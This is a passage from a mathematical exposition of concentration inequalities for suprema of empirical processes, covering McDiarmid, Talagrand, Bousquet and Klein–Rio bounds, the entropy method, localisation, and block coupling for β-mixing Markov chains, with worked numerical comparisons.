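The difference is tiny here, since $\frac12\log\log N$ is only 2.7 for $N=10^{100}$. The value of $\gamma_2$ is mainly theoretical. For Gaussian processes, Talagrand proved that it matches the expected supremum to within universal constants, so no upper bound can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Good sets $T_k$ are hard to construct, though, and most applications to learning still use covering numbers.

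### Computer-checked proofs

Textbook versions of these arguments skip conditions, in particular whether a supremum over uncountably many functions is a random variable. Two projects have written the theory in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) covers symmetrisation with the factor 2, Massart's lemma, linear predictors, and Dudley's bound with the constants 4 and 12 derived above. It also proves that for functions bounded by $b$, the supremum of the gaps exceeds $2\mathfrak R_n+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon^2/(2b^2)}$.

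Their theorem holds for countable classes, and for uncountable ones if the functions vary continuously with a parameter from a suitable space. Threshold functions do not vary continuously with $t$, because $f_t(x)$ jumps as $t$ passes $x$, so one has to restrict $t$ to rational numbers, which leaves the supremum unchanged.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) went further in *AI4SLT*, proving Dudley's bound for general sub-Gaussian processes, which are collections of random variables whose differences have Gaussian-type tails that scale with a distance between the indices. From it they derive error rates for least-squares regression with Gaussian noise, including the rate $\sigma^2r/n$ for linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a design matrix of rank $r$. An AI agent wrote the roughly 30,000 lines of Lean, largely to human plans, over some 500 hours of supervised work. Lean checks that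 a proof is correct, but not that the statement is the intended one. Three of the target statements were false, including a bound on how fast covering numbers grow as the radius halves. The agent kept failing to prove them, and humans found the counterexamples.

The two developments also show which parts of the theory need independence. Sonoda and colleagues build independence into the sample space and call it essential for symmetrisation. Zhang and colleagues' chaining theorem requires the tail condition on differences but not independence, so it applies to a Markov path whenever a Hoeffding-type inequality establishes that condition.

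## How far the supremum strays from its average: Talagrand's inequality for independent data

Symmetrisation and chaining bound $\mathbb EZ$. An analyst has only one sample, so we also need to bound how far $Z$ can exceed $\mathbb EZ$ on that sample.

To compare the available bounds, suppose we have $n=10{,}000$ independent observations and a class of functions, each with mean zero, variance 0.01 and values between $-1$ and 1. The class contains the negative of each of its functions, so $Z=\sup_f\sum_i f(X_i)$ needs no absolute value. Suppose also that $\mathbb EZ=50$. We want a threshold that $Z-\mathbb EZ$ exceeds with probability at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. McDiarmid's inequality gives 316, while the best version of Talagrand's inequality gives 46.

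### McDiarmid's inequality

Let $Z$ be a function of independent observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$ that changes by at most $c_i$ when only $X_i$ changes. Let $M_i=\mathbb E[Z\mid X_1,\dots,X_i]$ be the forecast of $Z$ after $i$ observations, so $M_0=\mathbb EZ$ and $M_n=Z$. The revisions $D_i=M_i-M_{i-1}$ add up to $Z-\mathbb EZ$. Each $D_i$ is a *martingale difference*, meaning that its average is zero given the earlier observations.

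Because the later observations are independent of $X_i$, a different value of $X_i$ leaves their distribution alone and changes the forecast $M_i$ by at most $c_i$. Given the past, $D_i$ therefore lies in an interval of length $c_i$, and Hoeffding's bound on exponential moments applies to it. Averaging over the last observation first,

$$\mathbb E\,e^{t(Z-\mathbb EZ)}=\mathbb E\Big[e^{t(D_1+\dots+D_{n-1})}\,\mathbb E\big[e^{tD_n}\mid X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}\big]\Big]\le e^{t^2c_n^2/8}\;\mathbb E\,e^{t(D_1+\dots+D_{n-1})}.$$

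Repeating this for the other observations leaves $\exp(t^2\sum_ic_i^2/8)$, and the best choice of $t$ gives McDiarmid's inequality:

$$\Pr(Z\ge\mathbb EZ+x)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{2x^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Big).$$

The calculation works for any martingale whose differences, given the past, lie in intervals of length $c_i$, so it doesn't require independence. This general result is Azuma's inequality. McDiarmid's inequality uses independence only to show that the differences lie in such intervals, which have to be longer for a Markov path.

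In the example, replacing one observation changes every sum by at most 2, so $Z$ also changes by at most 2. The bound becomes $\exp(-x^2/(2n))$, which equals $e^{-5}$ at $x\approx316$, more than six times the expected supremum.

McDiarmid's inequality ignores variance, so its high-probability bound on the deviation would still be 316 if every function were zero on 99.99% of the observations. In the example, the sum of any single function in the class has a standard deviation of 10, and Bernstein's inequality gives a high-probability bound of only 33 on its deviation.

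Bringing variance into a bound on a supremum is harder, because there are several ways to define the variance of a class. Suppose the class has one function for each of 100 equally likely cells, equal to 0.99 on its cell and $-0.01$ elsewhere, together with the negatives. Each function has variance 0.0099. But at every observation some function equals 0.99, so if we take the largest square at each observation and add them up, we get 9,801, hardly less than $n$. The *strong variance*

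$$V=\mathbb E\sup_f\sum_i f(X_i)^2$$

uses one function for the whole sample. Here that function belongs to the fullest cell, which holds about 125 observations, so $V\approx124$. The *weak variance* $\sigma^2=\sup_f\mathrm{Var}f(X)$ uses a function fixed before the sample is drawn, and $n\sigma^2=99$.

### Talagrand's theorem and its constants

Michel Talagrand proved in 1996 that a bound like Bernstein's holds for the supremum, with the strong variance in place of the variance of a sum. In the form given by Massart (2000), in *About the constants in Talagrand's concentration inequalities for empirical processes*, the observations are independent and identically distributed, the class is countable, and $|f|\le b$ for every $f$. There are then universal constants $K,K',c_1,c_2$ such that for every $x>0$

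$$\Pr(Z\ge\mathbb EZ+x)\le K\exp\Big(-\frac{x}{K'b}\log\Big(1+\frac{bx}{V}\Big)\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(Z\ge\mathbb EZ+x)\le K\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2(c_1V+c_2bx)}\Big).$$

The same bounds hold for deviations below the average. They depend on the class only through $V$ and $b$, however many functions it has. For a class with one mean-zero function, Bernstein's inequality is the second bound with $K=c_1=1$ and $c_2=1/3$. Massart asked whether these constants work for every class.

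Talagrand's proof was intricate and its constants were poor. Later proofs in the same style are shorter, but their constants are still poor. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Talagrand's concentration inequality for empirical processes* uses a method called control by two points. If a set $A$ of samples has probability at least ½, then with probability at least $1-4\cdot2^{-t}$ there are two samples in $A$ such that all but $t$ coordinates of a new sample each match the corresponding coordinate of at least one of them. Taking $A$ to be the samples where a random version of the strong variance is at most its median shows that this variance is rarely much larger than average. In the running example, the resulting bound on $Z$ gives an allowance of about 800, which is worse than McDiarmid's.

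Part of the difficulty is that $V$ is itself the expectation of a supremum. The tools of the previous section bound it in terms of the weak variance:

$$V\le n\sigma^2+2\,\mathbb E\sup_f\sum_i\varepsilon_if(X_i)^2\le n\sigma^2+4b\,\mathbb E\sup_f\sum_i\varepsilon_if(X_i)\le n\sigma^2+8b\,\mathbb EZ.$$

The proof uses symmetrisation, then the contraction principle (squaring is $2b$-Lipschitz on $[-b,b]$), then symmetrisation in reverse. In the example this gives $V\le500$.

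Massart proved a bound that uses the weak variance directly. For every $\eta>0$ and $x>0$,

$$\Pr\Big(Z\ge(1+\eta)\,\mathbb EZ+\sqrt{8n\sigma^2x}+\big(2.5+32/\eta\big)bx\Big)\le e^{-x}.$$

For deviations below the average, 8 becomes 10.8 and 32 becomes 43.2. With the best $\eta$, about 1.8, the allowance in the example is 255. Massart conjectured that 8 could be replaced by 2, the constant for a single function. Rio (2002), in *Une inégalité de Bennett pour les maxima de processus empiriques*, proved this for identically distributed observations, and Bousquet (2002), in *A Bennett concentration inequality and its application to suprema of empirical processes*, then improved the remaining constant. Bousquet's inequality requires identically distributed observations and mean-zero functions with $|f|\le b$. Setting $v=n\sigma^2+2b\,\mathbb EZ$,

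$$\Pr\Big(Z\ge\mathbb EZ+\sqrt{2vx}+\frac{bx}3\Big)\le e^{-x}.$$

If $Z$ is the sum of a single function, then $\mathbb EZ=0$ and this is exactly Bernstein's inequality. In the example, $v=100+100=200$, so the allowance is $\sqrt{2000}+5/3\approx46$. Bousquet's inequality remains the standard version. For example, *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) applies it to truncated functions.

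For the lower tail, Klein (2002), in *Une inégalité de concentration à gauche pour les processus empiriques*, obtained the conjectured variance constant. Klein and Rio (2005), in *Concentration around the mean for maxima of empirical processes*, then dropped the assumption of identical distributions. For functions with values in $[-1,1]$, and with $n\sigma^2$ now standing for the largest variance of any one sum, they proved

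$$\Pr(Z\ge\mathbb EZ+x)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2v+3x}\Big),\qquad\Pr(Z\le\mathbb EZ-x)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2v+2x}\Big).$$

At failure probability $e^{-5}$ the lower allowance is exactly 50, so the inequality shows only that $Z$ is at least 0, which is always true in the example. With 95% confidence it shows that $Z$ is at least 12.

| Upper-tail bound | Variance it uses | Allowance in the example |
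|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid | none | 316 |
| Massart | weak | 255 |
| Klein and Rio | weak | 53 |
| Bousquet | weak | 46 |
| Bernstein, one fixed function | its own | 33 |

All of these bounds require bounded functions. If the functions are unbounded and have only a few finite moments, exponential tails cannot be guaranteed. For this case, *New concentration inequalities for suprema of empirical processes* (Lederer and van de Geer, 2014) bounds the moments of the deviation instead.

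The bounds also contain $\mathbb EZ$, which the analyst does not know. But the signed sum of the previous section is also the supremum of an empirical process, so it concentrates too, and a single draw of random signs can stand in for the expectation. For functions with $|f|\le\frac12$, not necessarily of mean zero, and $\sigma^2\ge\sup_f\mu(f^2)$, the lecture notes *Talagrand's concentration inequality for the suprema of the empirical process* derive

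$$\sup_f|\mu_n(f)-\mu(f)|\le3\sup_f\Big|\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_if(X_i)\Big|+4\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2x}n}+\frac{70x}{3n}$$

with probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$.

### Where the variance factor comes from

The term $2b\,\mathbb EZ$ in Bousquet's variance factor already appears in a short bound on the variance of $Z$, so it is not just an artefact of an exponential-moment calculation. Take $b=1$ and a finite class. Let $Z_i=\sup_f\sum_{j\ne i}f(X_j)$ be the supremum with observation $i$ left out, and let $\mathbb E_i$ average over $X_i$ with the other observations held fixed.

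The martingale differences $D_i$ are uncorrelated, so $\mathrm{Var}Z=\sum_i\mathbb ED_i^2$. By independence, $D_i$ is the average of $Z-\mathbb E_iZ$ given $X_1,\dots,X_i$, and averaging cannot increase a mean square. Finally, $\mathbb E_iZ$ is the best constant approximation to $Z$ when only $X_i$ varies, and $Z_i$ is another constant. Together these steps prove a form of the *Efron–Stein inequality*:

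$$\mathrm{Var}Z\le\sum_i\mathbb E(Z-Z_i)^2.$$

Let $\hat f$ be the function that attains $Z$ and $f_i$ the one that attains $Z_i$. Then $f_i(X_i)\le Z-Z_i\le\hat f(X_i)\le1$, and so

$$(Z-Z_i)^2-f_i(X_i)^2=\big(Z-Z_i+f_i(X_i)\big)\big(Z-Z_i-f_i(X_i)\big)\le2\big(Z-Z_i-f_i(X_i)\big).$$

The choice of $f_i$ does not depend on $X_i$. Hence $f_i(X_i)$ has mean zero and variance at most $\sigma^2$ under $\mathbb E_i$, which gives $\mathbb E_i(Z-Z_i)^2\le\sigma^2+2\,\mathbb E_i(Z-Z_i)$. Moreover $\sum_iZ_i\ge\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\hat f(X_j)=(n-1)Z$, so the differences $Z-Z_i$ add up to at most $Z$. Summing over $i$,

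$$\mathrm{Var}Z\le n\sigma^2+2\,\mathbb EZ.$$

In the example, the standard deviation of $Z$ is therefore at most 14, whereas the martingale argument behind McDiarmid's inequality only gives a bound of 100. The proof also shows why Bousquet's inequality assumes identical distributions. If the distributions differed, the sum over $i$ would contain the largest variance at each observation, possibly for a different function each time. Klein and Rio avoid this with a longer argument.

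The bound is loose for some classes. For the 100 cells, $\mathbb EZ$ is about 27 and the bound on the standard deviation is 12, but the true standard deviation is about 4. The gap arises because the maximum of many nearly independent sums varies less than any one of them.

### The entropy method

To get exponential tails, Michel Ledoux replaced variance by entropy in 1996, and Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2003), in *Concentration inequalities using the entropy method*, developed the approach into a general toolkit. The entropy of a positive random variable $Y$ is

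$$\mathrm{Ent}(Y)=\mathbb E[Y\log Y]-\mathbb EY\log\mathbb EY.$$

Like a variance, entropy is never negative and is zero only for a constant. If $F(t)=\mathbb Ee^{tZ}$, then $\mathrm{Ent}(e^{tZ})=tF'(t)-F(t)\log F(t)$, so an upper bound on the entropy gives a differential inequality for $F$. The proof has three steps.

*Tensorisation* reduces the problem to one observation at a time. Writing $\mathrm{Ent}_i$ for the entropy when only $X_i$ varies,

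$$\mathrm{Ent}(Y)\le\sum_i\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Ent}_i(Y).$$

To see this, put $Y_i=\mathbb E[Y\mid X_1,\dots,X_i]$. Then $\log(Y/\mathbb EY)$ is the sum of the terms $\log(Y_i/Y_{i-1})$, and $\mathrm{Ent}(Y)$ is the sum of $\mathbb E[Y\log(Y_i/Y_{i-1})]$. By a standard duality formula, $\mathbb E_i[YU]\le\mathrm{Ent}_i(Y)$ whenever $\mathbb E_ie^U=1$. The choice $U=\log(Y_i/Y_{i-1})$ satisfies this condition because averaging $Y_i$ over $X_i$ alone gives $Y_{i-1}$. This averaging identity requires independence and fails on a Markov path.

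A *modified logarithmic Sobolev inequality* then bounds the entropy for one observation. For any constant $u>0$, $\mathrm{Ent}(Y)\le\mathbb E[Y\log(Y/u)-Y+u]$. Applying this under $\mathbb E_i$ with $Y=e^{tZ}$ and $u=e^{tZ_i}$, and writing $\varphi(s)=e^s-s-1$, we get

$$tF'(t)-F(t)\log F(t)\le\sum_i\mathbb E\big[e^{tZ}\varphi\big(-t(Z-Z_i)\big)\big].$$

For small $t$ the right-hand side is close to $\frac{t^2}2\sum_i\mathbb E(Z-Z_i)^2$, which gives the Efron–Stein bound again. The original logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which Leonard Gross proved for Gaussian variables, has a squared gradient in place of these differences.

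*Herbst's argument* solves the differential inequality. Suppose the right-hand side is at most $\frac12vt^2F(t)$. Dividing by $t^2F(t)$ turns the left-hand side into the derivative of $\frac1t\log F(t)$, so this derivative is at most $v/2$. As $t\to0$, $\frac1t\log F(t)$ tends to $\mathbb EZ$, so $\log F(t)\le t\,\mathbb EZ+vt^2/2$. The probability that $Z$ exceeds its average by $x$ is then at most $e^{-x^2/(2v)}$. *Thermodynamics and concentration* (2012) shows that the method also yields McDiarmid's inequality.

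For functions with values in $[0,1]$, Massart's version of the argument fits in a few lines. Here $0\le Z-Z_i\le1$, and convexity of $\varphi$ gives $\varphi(-t(Z-Z_i))\le(Z-Z_i)\,\varphi(-t)$. The differences add up to at most $Z$, so the right-hand side is at most $\varphi(-t)F'(t)$. Since $t-\varphi(-t)=1-e^{-t}$, the differential inequality becomes

$$(1-e^{-t})\,\frac{F'(t)}{F(t)}\le\log F(t).$$

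This is the condition for $\log F(t)/(e^t-1)$ to be non-increasing in $t$. The ratio tends to $\mathbb EZ$ as $t\to0$, so $\log F(t)\le(e^t-1)\,\mathbb EZ$. The right-hand side is the log moment generating function of a Poisson variable with mean $\mathbb EZ$, so the upper tail bound it gives for that variable also holds for $Z$, however large the class.

Mean-zero functions are harder because $Z-Z_i$ can be negative. Massart compares $Z$ with its value after replacing $X_i$ by an independent copy, which introduces a random version of the strong variance. This random variance is a supremum of sums of non-negative terms, so the Poisson bound controls it. The argument applies the entropy inequality twice, which inflates the constants. Bousquet's proof instead keeps the terms $f_i(X_i)$, as in the variance calculation above, and gives $\log F(t)\le t\,\mathbb EZ+v\varphi(t)$ with $v=n\sigma^2+2\,\mathbb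 EZ$.

Bounding the lower tail requires negative $t$, for which $e^{tZ}$ is no longer an increasing convex function of the values $f(X_i)$. To handle this, Klein and Rio add to each function's sum a $t$-dependent correction that makes the relevant exponential average equal to 1 for every function.

### Localisation: from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$

The deviation term in Bousquet's inequality shrinks when all the functions have small variance. This seldom helps much for the whole class, since some function usually has a variance of order 1, and the excess risk bound $2Z/n$ is then of order $1/\sqrt n$ at best. But empirical risk minimisation is likely to pick a function near the best one, $f^*$, with nearly the same loss as $f^*$ on most observations. *Localisation* therefore applies the bound only to functions near $f^*$.

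For each predictor $f$, let $g_f$ be its loss minus the loss of $f^*$. The average $\mu(g_f)$ is then the excess risk of $f$, and the empirical minimiser $\hat f$ satisfies $\mu_n(g_{\hat f})\le0$. The argument needs a *variance condition*: for some constant $B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_f)\le B\,\mu(g_f)\quad\text{for every }f.$$

A predictor that is nearly as good as $f^*$ must then have nearly the same loss as $f^*$ almost everywhere.

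Squared error satisfies the condition with $B=4$ if the class is convex and $|f(x)-y|\le1$ throughout. Pointwise, $|g_f|=|f-f^*|\,|f+f^*-2y|\le2|f-f^*|$, so the variance is at most $4\,\mathbb E(f-f^*)^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mu(g_f)=\mathbb E(f-f^*)^2+2\,\mathbb E\big[(f-f^*)(f^*-y)\big],$$

and the cross term cannot be negative, because otherwise a small step from $f^*$ towards $f$ would lower the risk. If the class contains the true regression function, which gives the average of $y$ for each $x$, the cross term is zero and convexity is unnecessary.

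With finitely many functions, Bernstein's inequality is enough. Take a class of $N$ predictors that contains the true regression function. If $f$ has excess risk $r$, then $g_f$ has variance at most $4r$ and strays at most 2 from its mean. The probability that $f$ nevertheless does at least as well as $f^*$ on the sample is at most

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{nr^2}{2(4r+2r/3)}\Big)=\exp\Big(-\frac{3nr}{28}\Big).$$

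The variance condition replaces the $r^2$ in the exponent of Hoeffding's inequality with $r$. A union bound then shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess risk of $\hat f$ is at most $\frac{28}3\log(N/\delta)/n$. With 1,000 predictors, 100,000 observations and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 0.0009. Using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the largest gap over the class instead gives an excess risk bound of 0.015.

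For infinite classes, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, combine Bousquet's inequality with a measure of how rich the class is near $f^*$. Let $R(r)$ be the one-sided Rademacher complexity of all functions $\alpha g_f$ with $0\le\alpha\le1$ and variance at most $r$. This is a *local Rademacher complexity*. Because the set contains every scaled-down copy of its members, $R(r)/\sqrt r$ never increases with $r$. The equation

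$$B\,R(r)=r$$

therefore has a single positive solution $r^*$, unless $R$ is zero everywhere.

The proof scales down the functions with large variance. Fix $r\ge r^*$, and multiply each $g_f$ whose variance exceeds $r$ by $r/\mathrm{Var}(g_f)$. All the resulting functions $\tilde g_f$ have variance at most $r$ and belong to the set that defines $R(r)$. For losses in $[0,1]$, symmetrisation and Bousquet's inequality give, with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$,

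$$W=\sup_f\big(\mu(\tilde g_f)-\mu_n(\tilde g_f)\big)\le3R(r)+\sqrt{\frac{2rx}n}+\frac{14x}{3n}.$$

The right-hand side grows no faster than $\sqrt r$, because $R(r)\le\sqrt{rr^*}/B$. Some $r$ of order $r^*+x/n$ (for fixed $B$) therefore makes it at most $r/(2B)$. Now suppose $g_{\hat f}$ had variance above $r$. Undoing the scaling would give

$$\mu(g_{\hat f})-\mu_n(g_{\hat f})\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g_{\hat f})}{r}\,W\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g_{\hat f})}{2B}\le\frac{\mu(g_{\hat f})}2.$$

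Since $\mu_n(g_{\hat f})\le0$, this implies $\mu(g_{\hat f})\le0$. The variance is then zero by the variance condition, which is a contradiction. So $g_{\hat f}$ has variance at most $r$, and the excess risk is at most $W\le r/(2B)$. With Bartlett and colleagues' constants, the excess risk is at most $7r^*/B+(22+6B)x/n$.

van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, organises many rate proofs in the same way: an inequality that holds because $\hat f$ minimises the empirical risk, a concentration bound near $f^*$, and a fixed-point equation. The method has reached reinforcement learning too. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses it to get a fast rate when estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy generated.

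The solution $r^*$ depends on how quickly the class thins out near $f^*$:

- For linear predictors with $k$ features, the local complexity is of order $\sqrt{kr/n}$, so $r^*$ is of order $k/n$.
- For classes of $\{0,1\}$-valued functions with VC dimension $d$, Bartlett and colleagues obtain $d\log(n/d)/n$.
- For the class that zigzag functions covered in the previous section, where $\log N(u)$ grows like $1/u$, Dudley's integral up to $\sqrt r$ is of order $r^{1/4}$, and solving $r^{1/4}/\sqrt n=r$ gives $n^{-2/3}$. This beats $n^{-1/2}$ but falls short of $1/n$.

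The constants are large. Bartlett and colleagues' bound in terms of the predictors themselves has $705\,r^*$ as its main term for squared error. With 10 features and 100,000 observations, this term is 0.07. If $\|w\|\le\frac12$, $\|x\|\le1$ and $|y|\le\frac12$, the contraction argument of the previous section bounds the expected excess risk by $2/\sqrt n\approx0.006$ without localisation. The localised bound is smaller only beyond about 12 million observations. Bartlett and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and expected more effort to improve them a great deal.

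The variance condition is restrictive, even for a class of two classifiers. Suppose one always answers "yes", the other always answers "no", and the correct answer is "yes" with probability $\frac12+\theta$. The worse classifier has excess risk $2\theta$, but the two losses differ on every observation, so the variance of their difference is close to 1 for small $\theta$. No method can reliably tell which classifier is better from far fewer than $1/\theta^2$ observations, so the $1/\sqrt n$ rate is unavoidable. Fast rates in classification therefore need an assumption that the labels are rarely close to a coin toss. Without one, Bartlett and colleagues bound the excess risk by a constant times $\sqrt{L^*r^*}+r^*$, where $L^*$ is the risk of the best function in the class and $r^*$ is now computed from the losses themselves. This bound gives the fast rate when $L^*$ is zero.

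Localisation also depends on a concentration inequality with the variance in its leading term. If we used McDiarmid's inequality in the proof, the term $\sqrt{2rx/n}$ would become a multiple of $\sqrt{x/n}$ for every $r$, and the final bound would again be of order $1/\sqrt n$. An inequality for Markov chains that uses only the range of the functions therefore cannot give fast rates with this proof.

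For finite classes, Jiang, Sun and Fan's Bernstein inequality for Markov chains is enough. The variance condition involves only the stationary distribution, so it carries over unchanged. For a chain with $\lambda=0.9$, like the two-state chain, the probability above becomes $\exp(-nr/352)$. The bound for 1,000 predictors and 100,000 steps rises from 0.0009 to 0.035, while Hoeffding's inequality for the same chain gives 0.063. The bound still shrinks at the rate $1/n$, but at this sample size localisation improves it by a factor of less than 2, compared with about 16 for independent data. Infinite classes need a version of Bousquet's inequality that holds along a path, and a substitute for the symmetrisation step that introduces $R(r)$.

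## Cutting the path into nearly independent blocks

Observations far apart on a path are almost independent, even when neighbouring ones are strongly dependent. Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, used this to extend the theory of suprema to dependent data. Her method cuts the path into blocks, replaces the blocks with independent copies, and treats each block as one observation. The classical tools, including symmetrisation, then apply, but with a smaller sample and a small extra failure probability.

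### Odd blocks and even blocks

We cut a stationary path of $n=2mk$ steps into $2m$ consecutive blocks of length $k$, and call the odd-numbered blocks $H_1,\dots,H_m$ and the even-numbered ones $T_1,\dots,T_m$. The method uses each family separately. The block $T_i$ lies between $H_i$ and $H_{i+1}$, so the last step of $H_i$ and the first step of $H_{i+1}$ are $k+1$ steps apart.

Write $\mu_H(f)$ and $\mu_T(f)$ for the averages of $f$ over the odd and the even blocks. Since $\mu_n(f)$ is the mean of the two,

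$$\sup_f|\mu_n(f)-\mu(f)|\le\tfrac12\sup_f|\mu_H(f)-\mu(f)|+\tfrac12\sup_f|\mu_T(f)-\mu(f)|.$$

If the left-hand side exceeds $\varepsilon$, at least one of the suprema on the right does too. By stationarity these have the same distribution, so

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_f|\mu_n(f)-\mu(f)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le2\Pr\Big(\sup_f|\mu_H(f)-\mu(f)|>\varepsilon\Big).$$

### Berbee's coupling

The odd blocks are still slightly dependent. A lemma that Berbee proved in 1979 removes the dependence at a known cost. Let $V$ and $W$ be random variables with β-mixing coefficient $\beta(V,W)$ between them. Then there is a $W^*$ that has the same distribution as $W$, is independent of $V$, and satisfies

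$$\Pr(W^*\ne W)=\beta(V,W).$$

If $W$ takes finitely many values, one can construct $W^*$ explicitly. Let $q(w)$ be the probability that $W=w$, and $p(w\mid v)$ the same probability given $V=v$. Given $V=v$ and $W=w$, set $W^*=w$ with probability $\min(1,q(w)/p(w\mid v))$. Otherwise, draw $W^*$ from the values $w'$ with $q(w')>p(w'\mid v)$, with probabilities proportional to $q(w')-p(w'\mid v)$. Then $W^*$ has distribution $q$ for every $v$, so it is independent of $V$. Given $v$, the probability that $W^*\neq W$ is the total variation distance between $p(\cdot\mid v)$ and $q$, and the average of that distance over $v$ is the β-mixing coefficient.

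On the two-state chain, the state ten steps ahead equals the present state with probability 0.674. When it does, the coupling switches it with probability 0.26, so that each state has probability ½ given the present state. The coupling therefore alters 17% of observations at a gap of ten steps, which matches $\beta(10)=0.9^{10}/2$.

For a whole family of blocks, Barrera and Gobet (2021), in *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples*, apply the lemma repeatedly, starting from the last block. They replace $H_m$ by a copy that is independent of all the earlier blocks. Then they replace $H_{m-1}$ by a copy that is independent of the blocks before it and also of the new $H_m^*$. Because $H_m^*$ is independent of all the original earlier blocks, including it adds nothing to the β-mixing coefficient. Each step therefore costs only the coefficient between a block and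 its own past, which is at most $\beta(k+1)$. The first block needs no replacement, so

$$\Pr\big((H_1,\dots,H_m)\ne(H_1^*,\dots,H_m^*)\big)\le(m-1)\,\beta(k+1).$$

Yu's version compares expectations instead. Replacing the dependent blocks with independent ones changes the expectation of any function of the blocks with values in $[0,M]$ by at most $(m-1)M$ times the β-mixing coefficient. This follows from the coupling, since the function's values on the two sets of blocks can differ only when some block has changed. *Simultaneous Change-Point Inference for High-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (2026) still uses the device in much the same form, with failure probability at most $m\beta$.

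For the two-state chain with $n=100{,}000$, blocks of 110 steps give $m=454$ blocks in each family, with 120 steps left over. At this gap the coupling alters about one block in 240,000. The probability that it alters any block in either family is at most $2m\beta(111)\approx0.0038$. Blocks of 109 steps would raise this bound above 0.004.

### A tail bound for a whole class

With independent blocks in hand, any inequality for independent data will do. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, chose a classical one by David Pollard. Their Lemma 5 concerns a stationary β-mixing sequence and a class of functions with values in $[-K,K]$, subject to a measurability condition:

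$$\Pr\Big(\sup_f|\mu_n(f)-\mu(f)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le16\,\mathbb E\big[N_1(\varepsilon/8)\big]\exp\Big(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{128K^2}\Big)+2m\,\beta(k+1).$$

Here $N_1(u)$ is the covering number of the class at radius $u$, where the distance between two functions is their average absolute difference on the independent copies of the odd blocks.

The proof applies Pollard's inequality to the block sums $\bar f(H_i^*)=\sum_{t\in H_i}f(X_t^*)$. These lie in $[-kK,kK]$, and a gap of $\varepsilon$ in the average corresponds to a gap of $k\varepsilon$ in the mean block sum. The factor $k$ therefore cancels in the exponent, which depends on the number of blocks but not on $k$. It also cancels in the covering number, because the average distance between two functions' block sums is at most $k$ times their average distance over the individual steps, and the covering radius is also $k$ times as large.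 Passing from the path to the odd blocks doubles Pollard's factor from 8 to 16.

Earlier versions of the lemma had $\beta(k)$ in place of $\beta(k+1)$. Antos and colleagues traced the sharper index to Yu's original proof, but could not use it in their theorem about learning a policy from one recorded trajectory. Each observation in that theorem is a transition that includes the next state, so consecutive odd blocks are one step closer together.

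Lemma 5 is useless for the two-state chain at this sample size, even for the class containing only the $\pm1$-valued $f$. With $m=454$, the right-hand side falls to 0.05 only at $\varepsilon=1.28$, but the gap cannot exceed 1. A guarantee of 0.1 would need about 24 million steps. Most of this looseness is due to Pollard's constants. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the same blocks bounds the gap by 0.14 with 95% confidence, which is still nearly four times the 0.037 that Fan and colleagues' inequality gives for a single function.

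### Symmetrising over blocks

Symmetrisation failed on a path because exchanging a single observation with its copy changes the joint distribution. Exchanging a whole block does not, once the blocks are independent. Let $\mu_i(f)$ be the average of $f$ over $H_i^*$. Drawing a second family of blocks and repeating the argument for independent data gives

$$\mathbb E\sup_f\Big(\mu(f)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mu_i(f)\Big)\le2\,\mathbb E\sup_f\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\varepsilon_i\,\mu_i(f),$$

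with one random sign per block. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, then bound the right-hand side by the ordinary Rademacher complexity. Each $\mu_i(f)$ is an average over the $k$ positions in the block, and the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. For any one position, the $m$ observations in that position are independent draws from $\mu$. The right-hand side is therefore at most $2\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal F)$, the complexity for $m$ independent observations.

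McDiarmid's inequality handles the deviation from the mean, because changing one block changes the supremum by at most $M/m$ when the functions take values in $[0,M]$. The result is the Rademacher bound for independent data with $m$ in place of $n$. If $\delta>2(m-1)\beta(k)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\mu(f)\le\mu_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal F)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{2m}},\qquad\delta'=\delta-2(m-1)\beta(k).$$

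For losses in $[0,1]$ on data that mix like the two-state chain, the last term is 0.064 at $\delta=0.05$, compared with 0.004 for 100,000 independent observations. The complexity term grows by about the same factor. For the linear predictors with squared error considered earlier, the bound on the expected excess risk rises from 0.025 to 0.38, excluding a small coupling term.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh also prove a version that an analyst can compute from the data. It replaces $2\mathfrak R_m$ with twice the empirical Rademacher complexity of a thinned sample, which keeps the observation at the same position in each odd block. On the two-state chain, the thinned sample keeps every 220th step. The deviation term becomes $3M\sqrt{\log(4/\delta')/(2m)}$, and the coupling term doubles to $4(m-1)\beta(k)$.

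### Why 454 and not 5,263

The variance calculation gave the path of 100,000 steps an effective sample size of 5,263, whereas the block bounds work with 454, fewer by a factor of 11.6. The loss does not come from cutting the path up. The average of $f$ over a block of 110 steps has variance

$$\frac1k\cdot\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}-\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda^k)}{k^2(1-\lambda)^2}\approx0.158,$$

so 454 independent block averages are as accurate as 2,900 independent draws of $f$. That is about what one would expect from half the path.

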